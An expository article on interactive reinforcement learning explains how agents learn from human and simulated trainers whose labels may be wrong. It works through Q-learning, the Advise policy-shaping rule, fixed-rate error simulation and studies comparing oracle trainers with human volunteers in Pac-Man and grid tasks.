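# Simulated trainers and real human errors in interactive reinforcement learning

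## How trainers advise a learning agent, and why they are simulated

In interactive reinforcement learning, a trainer, usually a person, advises or criticises a computer program (the agent) while it learns to act. This extends ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from rewards alone. Good advice can greatly reduce the trial and error needed. But trainers make mistakes, so researchers have designed agents that give less weight to a trainer who seems unreliable. They have tested many of these agents with a simulated trainer, a second program that gives wrong answers at random, instead of a person.

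### A game on five squares

Murphy's (2024) overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, includes a game small enough to follow by hand. The game has five squares in a column. The agent starts on one of the three middle squares, numbered here 1 to 3 from the top, and moves up or down each turn. The game ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom square. Only the bottom square gives a reward, which is 1.

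The agent's state is the square it occupies, and its actions are up and down. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Anyone who can see the whole column can tell that the best policy is to go down every time. The agent doesn't know this at first and has to find the reward by moving around.

To do so it keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. This number, the Q-value, estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and acts well from then on. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones: a discount factor γ, which Murphy sets at 0.9, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. (The discount factor has nothing to do with discounting a trainer's advice, which comes up below.) After each move the agent revises one entry of the table by the rule known as Q-learning:

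Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the square the agent has left, a is the move it made, r is the reward it received and s′ is the square it reached. The "max" term is the highest entry for any move from the new square. The step size η sets how far the old entry shifts towards the new estimate. Murphy uses η = 1, so the new estimate replaces the old entry.

Every entry starts at 0. In Murphy's first game the agent wanders until it happens to step down from square 3, and the entry for that move becomes 1. In the second game it steps down from square 2 to square 3, earns nothing, but now finds an entry of 1 waiting there, so "down from 2" becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A game later "down from 1" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The reward's influence has spread back up the column one square per game. After a few more games the table settles:

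| State | Q-value of up | Q-value of down |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Square 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Square 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Going up from square 2 still has a value of 0.73, because the agent can turn round and come back; it only loses time.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might keep repeating the first one that worked and never try the others, so it also has to explore. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest entry otherwise. Exploring is quick with three squares, but it takes up most of the learning time on harder problems, where basic methods can need millions of samples to find a good policy (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*). A trainer who already knows something about the task can shorten that search.

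### What a trainer can tell the agent

A trainer watches the column and knows that the reward is at the bottom. (This and later examples on these squares are illustrations, not experiments.) The agent moves up from square 2, and the trainer presses a button marked "wrong". This is evaluative advice, a judgement of an action the agent has just taken. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) observe that such a trainer doesn't need to know how to solve the task, only to recognise a good or bad move after seeing its result.

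The agent can turn the label into reward, for instance by adding 1 for "right" and subtracting 1 for "wrong", and otherwise run Q-learning as before. Researchers call this reward shaping. The agent can also treat the label as evidence about which action is best in that state. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) takes this approach with its Advise algorithm.

The trainer could also recommend the next action before the agent moves, for example by saying "go down". This is called informative advice. It is harder for the trainer, who must know the right action in advance, but it can carry more information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, while a recommendation among n actions carries up to log₂ n bits, or three bits for eight actions, as Bignold and colleagues calculate. On the five squares, a verdict carries as much information as a recommendation,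 because there are only two moves and "wrong" after going up implies that down was right.

To give a preference label, the trainer watches two recorded clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. For example, if the agent goes straight down from square 1 to the reward in one clip and shuttles between squares 1 and 2 in the other, the trainer picks the first. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for this kind of learning, also lets the trainer call two clips equally good or discard the pair as impossible to compare. A separate model learns a reward function that fits the labels, and the agent trains on the rewards this model predicts. A wrong label can therefore affect behaviour in situations that no trainer judged.

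Trainers can also give other forms of advice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses six types of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, full demonstrations and corrections of a flawed attempt. Most research on unreliable trainers concerns simple labels, where an error is easy to define as pressing the wrong button.

### How far to trust the trainer

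Suppose the agent on the five squares has finished learning and its table reads as above. While exploring, it moves up from square 2, and the trainer accidentally labels the move "right". If the agent counts the label as a full point of reward, the entry for "up from 2" rises from 0.73 to 1.73. That is higher than the 0.90 for going down, so the agent now prefers the wrong move on square 2. If it instead counts the label as a tenth of a point, the entry rises only to 0.83 and the agent still prefers going down.

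Discounting here means giving a trainer's labels less weight because the trainer may be unreliable, which can slow learning when the trainer is right. Suppose the game is changed so that the bottom square gives a reward only some of the time, and a run of bad luck leads the agent to rate "down from 2" 0.3 lower than "up from 2". The trainer correctly presses "wrong" after an upward move. At full weight, that label corrects the mistake in one step, but at a tenth of that weight the mistake remains, and the agent must play more games to correct it. This wastes good advice and the trainer's time, which Bignold and colleagues list first among the barriers to using human trainers.

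Trusting advice too much can harm an agent's learning even when the advice sounds sensible. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned on its own to play a simplified version of the video game *Kangaroo*, with the threats removed, almost perfectly. When the researchers gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", its learning became markedly worse. The damage can also be hard to undo. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe methods that remove an action from the agent's options once a trainer has called it bad. If the trainer was mistaken, the agent never tries that action again, so it never gets the experience that would reveal the mistake.

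The right amount of trust depends on how often the trainer is right. Consistency, written C, is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. Score "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1, and let the trainer judge the best action in some state many times over. The labels will average

C − (1 − C) = 2C − 1.

A perfect trainer averages 1. A trainer who is right 80 per cent of the time averages 0.6, so the labels are still right on average, but the signal is weaker. At C = 0.5 the average is 0 and the labels carry no information. Below 0.5 the labels are wrong more often than right, and an agent that knew this could learn from them by reversing them.

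The agent usually isn't given the value of C, so it needs an estimate, written Ĉ, or something that serves the same purpose. Much of the research on discounting concerns how to get one. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) treat the adviser's reliability as another unknown fact about the world, which the agent infers as suggestions arrive. They note that earlier methods typically assumed reliability was known and constant. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) applies the idea to preference labels from several experts. Training raises the trust weight of a reliable expert and moves the weight back towards zero for an expert whose labels are close to random. The "flip" in the title refers to reversing the labels of adversarial experts, which makes them useful.

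### Why the trainer is often a program

Many researchers test such an agent with a simulated trainer, also called an oracle, instead of a person. The simulated trainer is a program, usually built from a policy already known to be good. For the five squares, it would need only one line of code, which labels every downward move "right" and every upward move "wrong".

The first reasons to simulate trainers are money and time. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) tested how an agent's performance changes with its trainer's accuracy and with how often the trainer is available. They combined six levels of each to make 36 simulated trainers and ran 100 experiments with each trainer, for a total of 3,600 training runs of up to 100 episodes each. A 2022 study of real people by largely the same group had twenty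 participants.

People also change during a study. They learn how the agent behaves, get tired or lose interest, so the tenth run with the same person is not a repeat of the first. New participants avoid this problem but differ in skill and teaching style, so an apparent difference between two agents may come from their trainers. A simulated trainer starts every run in the same condition. The stated aim of simulation in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is quick, repeatable testing that is less open to bias, and Metz and colleagues likewise chose simulated feedback for scale and reproducibility.

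Simulation also gives the experimenter more control. A volunteer can't be relied on to be wrong exactly 20 per cent of the time, but a program can. Griffith and colleagues could therefore vary consistency C and feedback likelihood L (the probability that the trainer gives any label after an action) separately. Some researchers want this control enough to impose the error rate even on a human trainer's advice. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) used both an oracle and a human adviser, and set the degree of uncertainty artificially for both, at fixed steps from 0 to 0.8.

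Lee and colleagues give another reason to simulate trainers, which is that the agent's final behaviour can then be scored exactly. A simulated trainer's preferences come from a reward function that the experimenter wrote, and the same function can grade the agent. With a human trainer there is no such exact standard, because the experimenter cannot observe the private sense of what is good behind that person's preferences.

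Bignold and colleagues argue for simulated trainers but call them "no replacement for actual humans" and recommend them for early development, when indicative results are enough. They add that a simulated trainer needs at least part of an existing solution to draw its advice from, so it can't be used to test agents on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi found the results for *Policy Shaping* promising but wanted them checked with human users, because the experiments had relied on an oracle.

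The simplest way to make a simulated trainer fallible is to add random errors. A fixed-rate trainer is a program that computes the correct label and then flips it with a probability that is the same for every label, independently of other flips. *B-Pref*, by Lee and colleagues, includes a simulated teacher called "Mistake" that flips each preference label with a probability of 10 per cent.

The independence of these errors matters because it lets an agent overcome them by collecting more advice. If a fixed-rate trainer with a 20 per cent error rate judges the same move on the same square five times, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is only about 6 per cent, and it keeps falling as labels accumulate. But a person who mistakenly believes that up is the right move from square 2 will press the wrong button all five times, and more labels from that person will not correct the error.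 People can also praise too often, respond late or make different errors as a session goes on.

In 2022, Bignold and colleagues discussed an earlier comparison of evaluative and informative advice that had used a simulated trainer. They warned that if real advisers differ from the simulation in accuracy or engagement, their effect on the agent may also differ. Even if an agent learns well from a simulated trainer with a fixed error rate of one in five, that rate alone isn't enough to predict whether the agent will learn well from a person who is wrong equally often.

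## Building a trainer with a fixed error rate, and what it has shown

A fixed-rate trainer takes only a few lines of code once a good policy exists. Griffith and colleagues tested their Advise algorithm in 2013 with a program that works like this:

1. Obtain a good policy for the task.
2. After each action by the agent, compare the action with that policy. The correct label is "right" if they match and "wrong" if they don't.
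3. Give a label with probability L, and otherwise stay silent.
4. Flip the label with probability 1 − C before it reaches the agent.

On the five squares with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, an agent that makes 100 moves will get about 50 labels, and about 10 of them will be wrong.

The first step, finding the best action in every state, takes the most work. For small versions of two video games, Griffith and colleagues had a person mark these actions by hand. For a larger game with 33,360 states, they ran a learning program 500 times, for 50,000 episodes each time, and took the action with the highest value in each state. Some states had several equally good actions. In the hand-labelled games, they added a small penalty to all but one of these, which changed the task slightly to fit a trainer who accepts only one answer.

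Other kinds of advice need small changes to the method. For preference labels, the program adds up the reward in each of two clips, picks the clip with the higher total and flips that choice at the fixed rate. For recommendations, the experimenter must also decide which wrong action to recommend, since there may be several. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, chose the action with the lowest value in the simulated trainer's table, so that every error did as much harm as possible. Picking a wrong action at random would give the same error rate but do less harm.

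### From labels to a policy

Advise turns a count of labels into a probability that an action is the best one. Suppose a trainer has judged one action in one state several times, with u labels of "right" and v labels of "wrong". If the action is the best one, each "right" has probability C and each "wrong" has probability 1 − C, so the probability of this record is proportional to

C^u (1 − C)^v.

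If the action isn't the best one, C and 1 − C change places:

(1 − C)^u C^v.

Before any labels arrive, the two cases count as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the action is best as the first expression divided by the sum of the two. Dividing top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves only the net label count, Δ = u − v:

P(action is best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Each net "right" multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which is 4 here, so two make the odds 16 to 1. At C = 0.55, each multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and it takes 14 to reach the same confidence. At C = 0.5, labels don't change the odds. Below 0.5, the multiplier is less than 1, so a "right" lowers the odds that the action is right, and the formula reverses the labels without any extra rule.

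Only the difference between the counts matters. Two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give 0.94, and so do twelve "right" and ten "wrong". That is correct if C is 0.8, but a trainer with that accuracy would rarely split 12 to 10 over the same move. A person seeing this record would suspect that the trainer was less reliable than assumed, or was unsure about this particular move. The formula can't account for either possibility because it takes C as given.

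The formula above treats each action separately, which allows for several good actions in one state. In the experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer has a single best action in mind. The labels for all the actions in a state then bear on one another, and the probability that action a is the best is proportional to

C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over all other actions j).

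The expression sets the odds between any two actions at C / (1 − C) raised to the difference between their net label counts. Suppose there are four possible moves, C = 0.8, and the net count is 2 for one move and 0 for the rest. The weights are then 16, 1, 1 and 1, and the favoured move gets a probability of 0.84. This is lower than 0.94 because each move started at a quarter instead of a half. On the five squares that offer two moves, the same values give 0.94 again.

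A reviewer of the paper thought the assumption that people know only one optimal action was too strong. Griffith and colleagues replied that it gets more information from each label, because approval of one action also counts as disapproval of the others. If the trainer approves of two actions, both still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly.

The agent is also learning from rewards, so it has a second opinion about what to do. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. By drawing a random value from each distribution many times and counting how often each action comes out on top, the agent gets a probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies this by the probability from the labels and rescales the results to add up to 1:

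π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a),

where π_R comes from rewards and π_F from feedback.

Suppose the agent on square 2 has had bad luck, and its own experience gives "down" a probability of 0.3 and "up" 0.7. Two net "right" labels for "down" at C = 0.8 weight the moves 16 to 1. The products are 4.8 for "down" and 0.7 for "up", so the agent now goes down with probability 0.87. But if long experience has given "down" a probability of 0.999, the agent still goes down about 98 per cent of the time when two mistaken labels favour "up". Discounting unreliable labels needs no separate rule, because as C approaches 0.5, π_F becomes uniform and the agent falls back on its own policy.

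Bayesian Q-learning tends to assign high confidence to its estimates too early, which gives π_R too much weight in the product. To correct for this, Griffith and colleagues hand-tuned an extra exploration setting for each game.

### The assumptions behind the rule

The mathematics is exact only for a trainer who behaves like the program in the recipe. In particular:

- Errors are independent. Knowing that the trainer got a move wrong once tells the agent nothing about the next label for that move.
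- One value of C holds in every state and throughout training, for easy and hard decisions alike.
- Flips are symmetric, so a good action gets a "wrong" as often as a bad action gets a "right".
- Each label refers to the action the agent has just performed, with no delay. Griffith and colleagues left the problem of matching late labels to actions for future work.
- Silence carries no information. The formula counts the labels that arrive and makes no use of L.

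Griffith and colleagues assumed that the person knows the right answer and that noise comes between what the person means and what the agent receives, as when a finger slips on a button. From this they concluded that, given enough time, any L above 0 and any C other than 0.5 should give the agent enough information to find the optimal policy. The conclusion depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a trainer keeps repeating one mistake, the formula will rate the wrong labels as almost certainly correct.

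The same reviewer raised a version of this problem before publication. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The trainer stops rewarding the earlier steps on purpose, so an expert's labels can be systematically inconsistent. Griffith and colleagues answered that such labels would steer exploration, and that the agent's own learned values should produce the right behaviour once the labels stopped. That is plausible, but Advise keeps old labels in its counts, so the agent's experience or later labels must eventually outweigh them.

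### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tried Advise on two small games. Their Pac-Man had a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent earned 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating both. It lost 1 point for each time step and 500 if the ghost caught it. Their Frogger had a 4 × 4 grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The agent earned 500 points for crossing the road and lost 500 if it was run over or landed in the water.

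They compared Advise with three other ways of using the same labels. Reward Shaping adds the label to the reward. Action Biasing leaves the learned Q-values unchanged and adds a bonus or penalty only when the agent chooses an action. With Control Sharing, the agent follows the labels with some probability and otherwise follows the policy it has learned itself. All three use an influence weight that rises by a fixed amount with each label and decays between labels. The weight therefore depends on how many labels the trainer has given and how recently, not on how often the trainer is right.

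The table gives each method's average result over 300 episodes. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as it would have without a trainer, and a negative score means it did worse.

| L | C | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
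| 0.1 | 1.0 | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

(The table printed in *Policy Shaping* appears to swap the L and C values of the cases with reduced frequency and reduced consistency. The values here follow the paper's text, which attributes the worst result to reduced consistency.)

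The most striking result is for Pac-Man at C = 0.55, where Control Sharing scored −2.87 and Advise −0.01. The settings explain much of the gap. In Control Sharing, a single label raised the probability of following the labels to 1, and that probability then fell by only 0.001 per step. Because the agent received a label after every action, it based almost every decision on labels that were right only 55% of the time.

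Advise avoided the damage but gained nothing from the trainer, because each label carried so little evidence. By the formula, the average evidence in one label, measured as the change in the logarithm of the odds, is (2C − 1) × ln(C / (1 − C)). This is 0.83 at C = 0.8 and 0.02 at C = 0.55, so about forty labels from the weaker trainer provide as much evidence as one from the better trainer. A test at C = 0.55 therefore mainly measures whether an agent can ignore a nearly useless trainer.

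Advise also had an advantage in this comparison because it received the true value of C, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for a perfect trainer and kept those settings when the labels got worse. They checked how much this mattered for Action Biasing by trying bonuses of 500 and 1,000. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 helped the agent at L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, but kept it far below an untrained agent at C = 0.55, where the best bonus was 0. The right bonus depends on the trainer's reliability, and they acknowledged that other settings might have improved the rival methods' scores. Even without retuning, Action Biasing scored 0.25 in Pac-Man at C = 0.8, compared with 0.13 for Advise.

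The rival methods' settings also depended on the size of the game. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars and trained agents for 50,000 episodes at L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. The agent using Advise still learned faster than the agent without a trainer. The other three methods made almost no difference, because their influence weights had been set for a game that took far fewer episodes to learn. C needed no adjustment, since it describes the trainer, not the game.

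### When the agent has the wrong value of C

An agent learning from a real person doesn't know the true value of C, the probability that a piece of feedback is correct. Griffith and colleagues therefore tested Advise with different estimates of it. Their simulated trainer gave feedback with probability L = 0.5 and had C = 0.8, while the agent's estimate, Ĉ, was set to 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. At Ĉ = 0.55 the agent learned about as slowly as it did without a trainer, because it gave good advice too little weight. At Ĉ = 1.0 it learned faster than with the correct value, in both games.

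Random errors tend to cancel out, which may partly explain why full trust in a trainer who is wrong one time in five beat the correct estimate. An agent with complete trust follows the action with the highest net count, and if a flipped label sends it to a bad action, the next few labels will probably push it away. Griffith and colleagues concluded that Ĉ should be the closest possible overestimate of C, though they warned that overestimating can lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare. This advice is risky for an agent that will learn from people, whose errors may not cancel out.

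In their paper's discussion, Griffith and colleagues wrote that a static model of C might not be enough for real people, and proposed estimating Ĉ while the person interacts with the agent.

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) extended Advise to several trainers and added an estimate of each trainer's reliability. Their method alternates between estimating which actions are best, given how reliable each trainer seems, and estimating how reliable each trainer is, given which actions seem best. It starts from the agent's own policy, so a trainer who keeps contradicting both the rewards and the other trainers ends up with a low reliability estimate.

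They tested it in a small Pac-Man game with true values of C of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. An agent that always assumed 0.8 did badly whenever the assumption was wrong, while the agent that estimated C did well at all four values. The best result came from the agent that assumed 0.8 when the true value was 0.8, so estimating C lowers performance when the trainer's reliability is already known.

In further experiments, Erskine and colleagues combined four simulated trainers with C = 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and let the agent ask for labels on the actions it was least sure about. One task was to control blood sugar in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. One simulated adult's blood sugar was in the healthy range for 60.6 per cent of the time during training without trainers, 80.4 per cent with labels on randomly chosen actions and 88.6 per cent with labels on the uncertain ones. Each simulated trainer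 kept the same C for the whole run, so these experiments show that an agent can find an unknown constant, but do not test whether it can follow a trainer whose accuracy changes. Erskine and colleagues leave the use of data from human trainers to future work.

### What a fixed-rate test can establish

The experimenter sets C and L directly, so a fixed-rate test can isolate the effect of each. If an agent's score falls when C drops from 0.8 to 0.55 and nothing else changes, the extra errors caused the fall.

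The program that flips the labels also uses the same model of error from which Advise was derived, so a good score confirms that the algorithm works when that model is true. A good score was not guaranteed, because Bayesian Q-learning only approximates the probabilities that Advise multiplies, and a faulty approximation could have lowered it.

Failing a test with a simulated trainer can be more informative than passing it, because independent errors are easy to average out. Control Sharing did serious harm even with errors that had no pattern. An agent that can't cope with such errors needs fixing before anyone tests it with volunteers.

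A fixed-rate test can also rank methods at a stated error rate, provided each method gets the same information and is tuned with equal care. The ranking applies only to the kind of error tested.

### Fixed error rates in current research

A simulated trainer that makes any mistakes is more realistic than the ones many researchers use. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) examined 18 papers on robots and agents that learn from feedback: 13 from three robotics conferences between 2020 and 2022, and 5 foundational ones, including *Policy Shaping*. Three of the 18 used only simulated trainers, five used only people and ten used both. Most of the 13 papers with simulated trainers used a single one that answered at once and never erred. One paper added an imperfect trainer with an error rate of 32.7 per cent.

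Huang and colleagues found that in 11 of the 18 papers, the researchers acknowledged some difference between simulated trainers and people, but discussed only one or two differences per paper, such as missed labels or occasional mistakes. The sample is small and mostly about robots, so its proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Fixed-rate flips remain common in work from 2025 and 2026, especially with preference labels. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) observe in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work on detecting bad labels used uniform errors, which did not depend on what the trainer was looking at. They took their error rates of 10 to 40 per cent from that work but made the errors depend on the clips.

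Some recent simulations combine the random flip with other faults. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) first applies faults such as giving more weight to the end of a clip, then flips each definite preference independently with a fixed probability. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew one of five faults at random for each label, which changed 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. They also left real human preferences to future work.

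The error rates that agents can tolerate in these tests vary too much for any single figure to be a useful guide. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used preference labels to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. An existing method succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, and in about 2 per cent when 15 per cent were wrong. Their own method, which uses the labels to correct a rough reward function that a person wrote beforehand, succeeded in 98.8 per cent of attempts at the lower error rate and 46 per cent at the higher one.

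Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers label clips for a different task, opening a window, and their method again learned faster than an existing one. The result is encouraging, but because the task was different, it doesn't show whether the volunteers were more like the trainer with 10 per cent errors or the one with 15.

Mesto and Cruz found that their agent failed when the simulated trainer's accuracy fell below 0.6, or when the trainer was available less than 60 per cent of the time. They tested 25 combinations of accuracy and availability, with 50 runs of each, on a grid where the goal moved every ten episodes. Their agent followed every recommendation it received, and every wrong recommendation was the worst action available. The thresholds, which Mesto and Cruz present as practical design guidelines, could be quite different for an agent that weighed its advice or a trainer that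 made milder mistakes.

Researchers also use fixed-rate flips to explain poor results with human labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's preferences contradicted the task's reward function 60 per cent of the time in one data set and 55 per cent in another, both for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. To see how such labels affect learning, the researchers added random errors to the labels for a four-legged robot. All the methods they tested got worse as the error rate approached 50 per cent. They concluded that the quality of the human labels was the main limit on their method in the pen task.

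Some decline is inevitable as the error rate nears 50 per cent, because a two-way label that is wrong half the time carries no information. But random flips may not describe the pen labels at all. If they did, reversing every label in the first data set would make the labels right 60 per cent of the time, and the agent could learn from them. People are at least as likely to have judged the clips by something the reward function leaves out, such as how smooth or deliberate the movement looked, in which case many of the "errors" were not accidental.

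## Deciding what counts as a mistake

An experimenter must decide which labels are right before saying that a trainer is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The usual standard is a reference policy, and a label counts as correct if an error-free simulated trainer built from that policy would have given the same one. Choosing the reference policy is easy on the five squares, because each square has one best move. Most tasks allow several good ways to proceed, so the error rate depends on which of them the reference policy follows.

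Suppose an agent has to cross an open grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Away from the edges, moving right and moving down are equally good. A human trainer approves of both and disapproves of moving left or up. If the reference policy goes right whenever it can, and the agent tries all four moves equally often, the trainer disagrees with the reference on every downward move, so C is 0.75. If the reference accepts every shortest route, the same labels give a C of 1. A fixed-rate simulated trainer built with a C of 0.75 would be much worse than the human, because it would approve a quarter of the steps away from the goal and the human approves none.

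### Twenty-six people and an oracle

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues ran into this problem when they used real people to test Advise, the rule that turns label counts into probabilities. They expected people's labels to be useful, but less useful than an oracle's.

The 26 volunteers first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised labelling. They then watched five-minute videos of games the experimenters had played on two small boards, winning some and losing others. The volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and Pac-Man stood still after each move to give them time. The volunteers and the oracle all judged the same videos, so differences in what the agent learned came from the labels and not from the situations each trainer saw.

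To build the oracle, the researchers ran Q-learning until it found a policy that always won. The oracle labeled actions by comparing them with this policy, but gave no label to any state-action pair that hadn't come up during the run.

An agent then learned each board from scratch over 1,000 games, with one trainer's labels available from the start. It assumed C = 0.7 whether the labels came from a person or the oracle. Agents always mastered these boards eventually, even without a trainer, so Cederborg and colleagues compared the average score over all 1,000 games, which is higher the sooner an agent learns. Scoring was the same as in Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man, where a win was worth 500 points.

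| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The oracle's labels added 18 points on each board. People's labels, under open instructions that said nothing about silence, added 36 and 59.

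The published margins of error for these human scores, about 1 and 4 points, are too narrow because they treat 780 training runs as independent, although the labels came from only 26 people. But even if all the variation came from differences between people, the margins would grow to only about 6 and 23 points, still less than the 18 and 41 points by which people outscored the oracle. The evidence about the oracle is weaker, because there was only one, and a different Q-learning run might have produced a better or worse one.

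Cederborg and colleagues examined the oracle's labels and found that it had marked some winning moves "wrong" because its own policy won in a different way. A person could instead approve of several good strategies. The oracle's labels were sound where only one move made sense, such as the only escape from the ghost.

In Advise, with C = 0.7, one "wrong" label lowers the probability that a move is good from 0.5 to 0.3, and three lower it to 0.07. Moves that never appeared in the videos stay at 0.5. When a video showed a winning move that the oracle's policy didn't use, the labels therefore pushed the agent towards moves that no one had judged.

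The oracle had a C of 1 when scored against its own policy. The same scoring would have counted a person's approval of a different winning move as an error. An error rate calculated this way would have ranked the oracle first, even though the agent learned less from its labels.

Cederborg and colleagues didn't test their explanation separately. In a follow-up from largely the same group, *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) point out that the experiment wasn't designed to test it. They suggest that people may instead have steered the agent towards winning strategies that are quicker to learn.

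The setting was also easy. People judged recordings, so they never had to respond to an agent that was changing as they taught it, and the boards were small enough for Q-learning to solve unaided. Cederborg and colleagues concluded that the algorithm's assumptions about people are reasonable. The scores support a narrower claim, that people's labels helped an agent that assumed C = 0.7. No one measured how often the 26 people were right, or whether their errors were independent. Since the oracle was flawed, the result doesn't show that people would beat one that recognised every winning move.

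### Whether silence counts as a label

The volunteers gave no label for about 30 per cent of the actions, so an experimenter measuring their accuracy has to decide how to count the unlabelled ones. Suppose a trainer labels 70 actions out of 100 and gets 56 right, an accuracy of 80 per cent. If silence counts as approval, and half of the 30 unlabelled actions were bad, the accuracy falls to 71 per cent.

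Cederborg and colleagues changed the instructions to try to control what silence meant. After the first round, they told 13 of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, so they should press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when sure that it had made the best move. They told the other 13 the reverse. Both groups then judged the same videos again, mirrored so that the volunteers wouldn't recognise them.

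Labels from the group told that silence meant "good" were less useful than before, and on the second board they were no more useful than the oracle's. Labels from the other group were almost as useful as under the open instructions. Fatigue or boredom can't easily explain the difference, because both groups did this task last. The first group's instructions may have made its labels less useful by setting a stricter standard, since "could have done better" applies to many moves that still win.

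The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence, using the labels from the open instructions. The agent learned faster when it counted silence as approval, even for the volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "bad".

Cederborg and colleagues caution against concluding that people who say nothing are content, because of a check they ran with two artificial sets of labels. One set marked every action in the videos "good" and the other marked every action "bad", and the first worked significantly better. Pac-Man won some of the recorded games, whereas an agent that moves at random almost always dies, so any label that draws the agent towards the recorded moves will tend to help. Reading silence as approval does this whatever the volunteers meant. In videos of a very bad player, the same reading might do harm.

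### Tasks with several optimal policies

In 2016, Sahni and colleagues looked at whether people favour one good solution over another. Ten graduate students labelled an agent's moves in a small grid with two equally good routes to the goal, one of which ran alongside pits that ended the game. In interviews afterwards, six said they had preferred the safer route and four said they had no preference. One participant wanted the agent to know more than one path. In a similar grid without pits, no one had a preference.

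The six may have acted on their preference and marked the first step towards the pits "wrong", while the others marked it "right". A reference that accepts both routes would count the "wrong" label as an error, and one that accepts only the safe route would count the "right" label as an error. The study can't show how large this effect would be, because it recorded what people said about their teaching but did not report how they labelled each move.

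The same team then compared teaching strategies with simulated trainers, described at more length in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*. Every oracle based its labels on at least one optimal policy, and gave a label with probability L = 0.3 wherever it had one to give. They differed in how many good solutions they approved:

- The all-policy oracle approved every optimal action.
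- The single-policy oracle approved one optimal action in each state and marked the rest "wrong".
- The single-path oracle did the same along one route and was silent everywhere else.
- The adaptive oracle began by approving every optimal action, then increasingly approved only the one that the agent had used most.

In the grid with pits, the all-policy oracle did not teach fastest, although the Pac-Man result suggests it would. Oracles that favoured the safe route did, and even the single-policy oracle that sent the agent past the pits did better than the all-policy one. The agent's average reward stayed measurably below the best possible until episode 109 with that single-policy oracle, and until episode 177 with the all-policy oracle. Sahni and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because an agent told that one of two good routes is wrong has less to explore.

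The order of the oracles changed when the agent started in a random place each time, on a larger grid where 57 states had two optimal actions. The all-policy and adaptive oracles did best, because the agent had to learn what to do in every state. Pac-Man may be closer to this case, since the ghost turns at random and the agent can't keep to one route.

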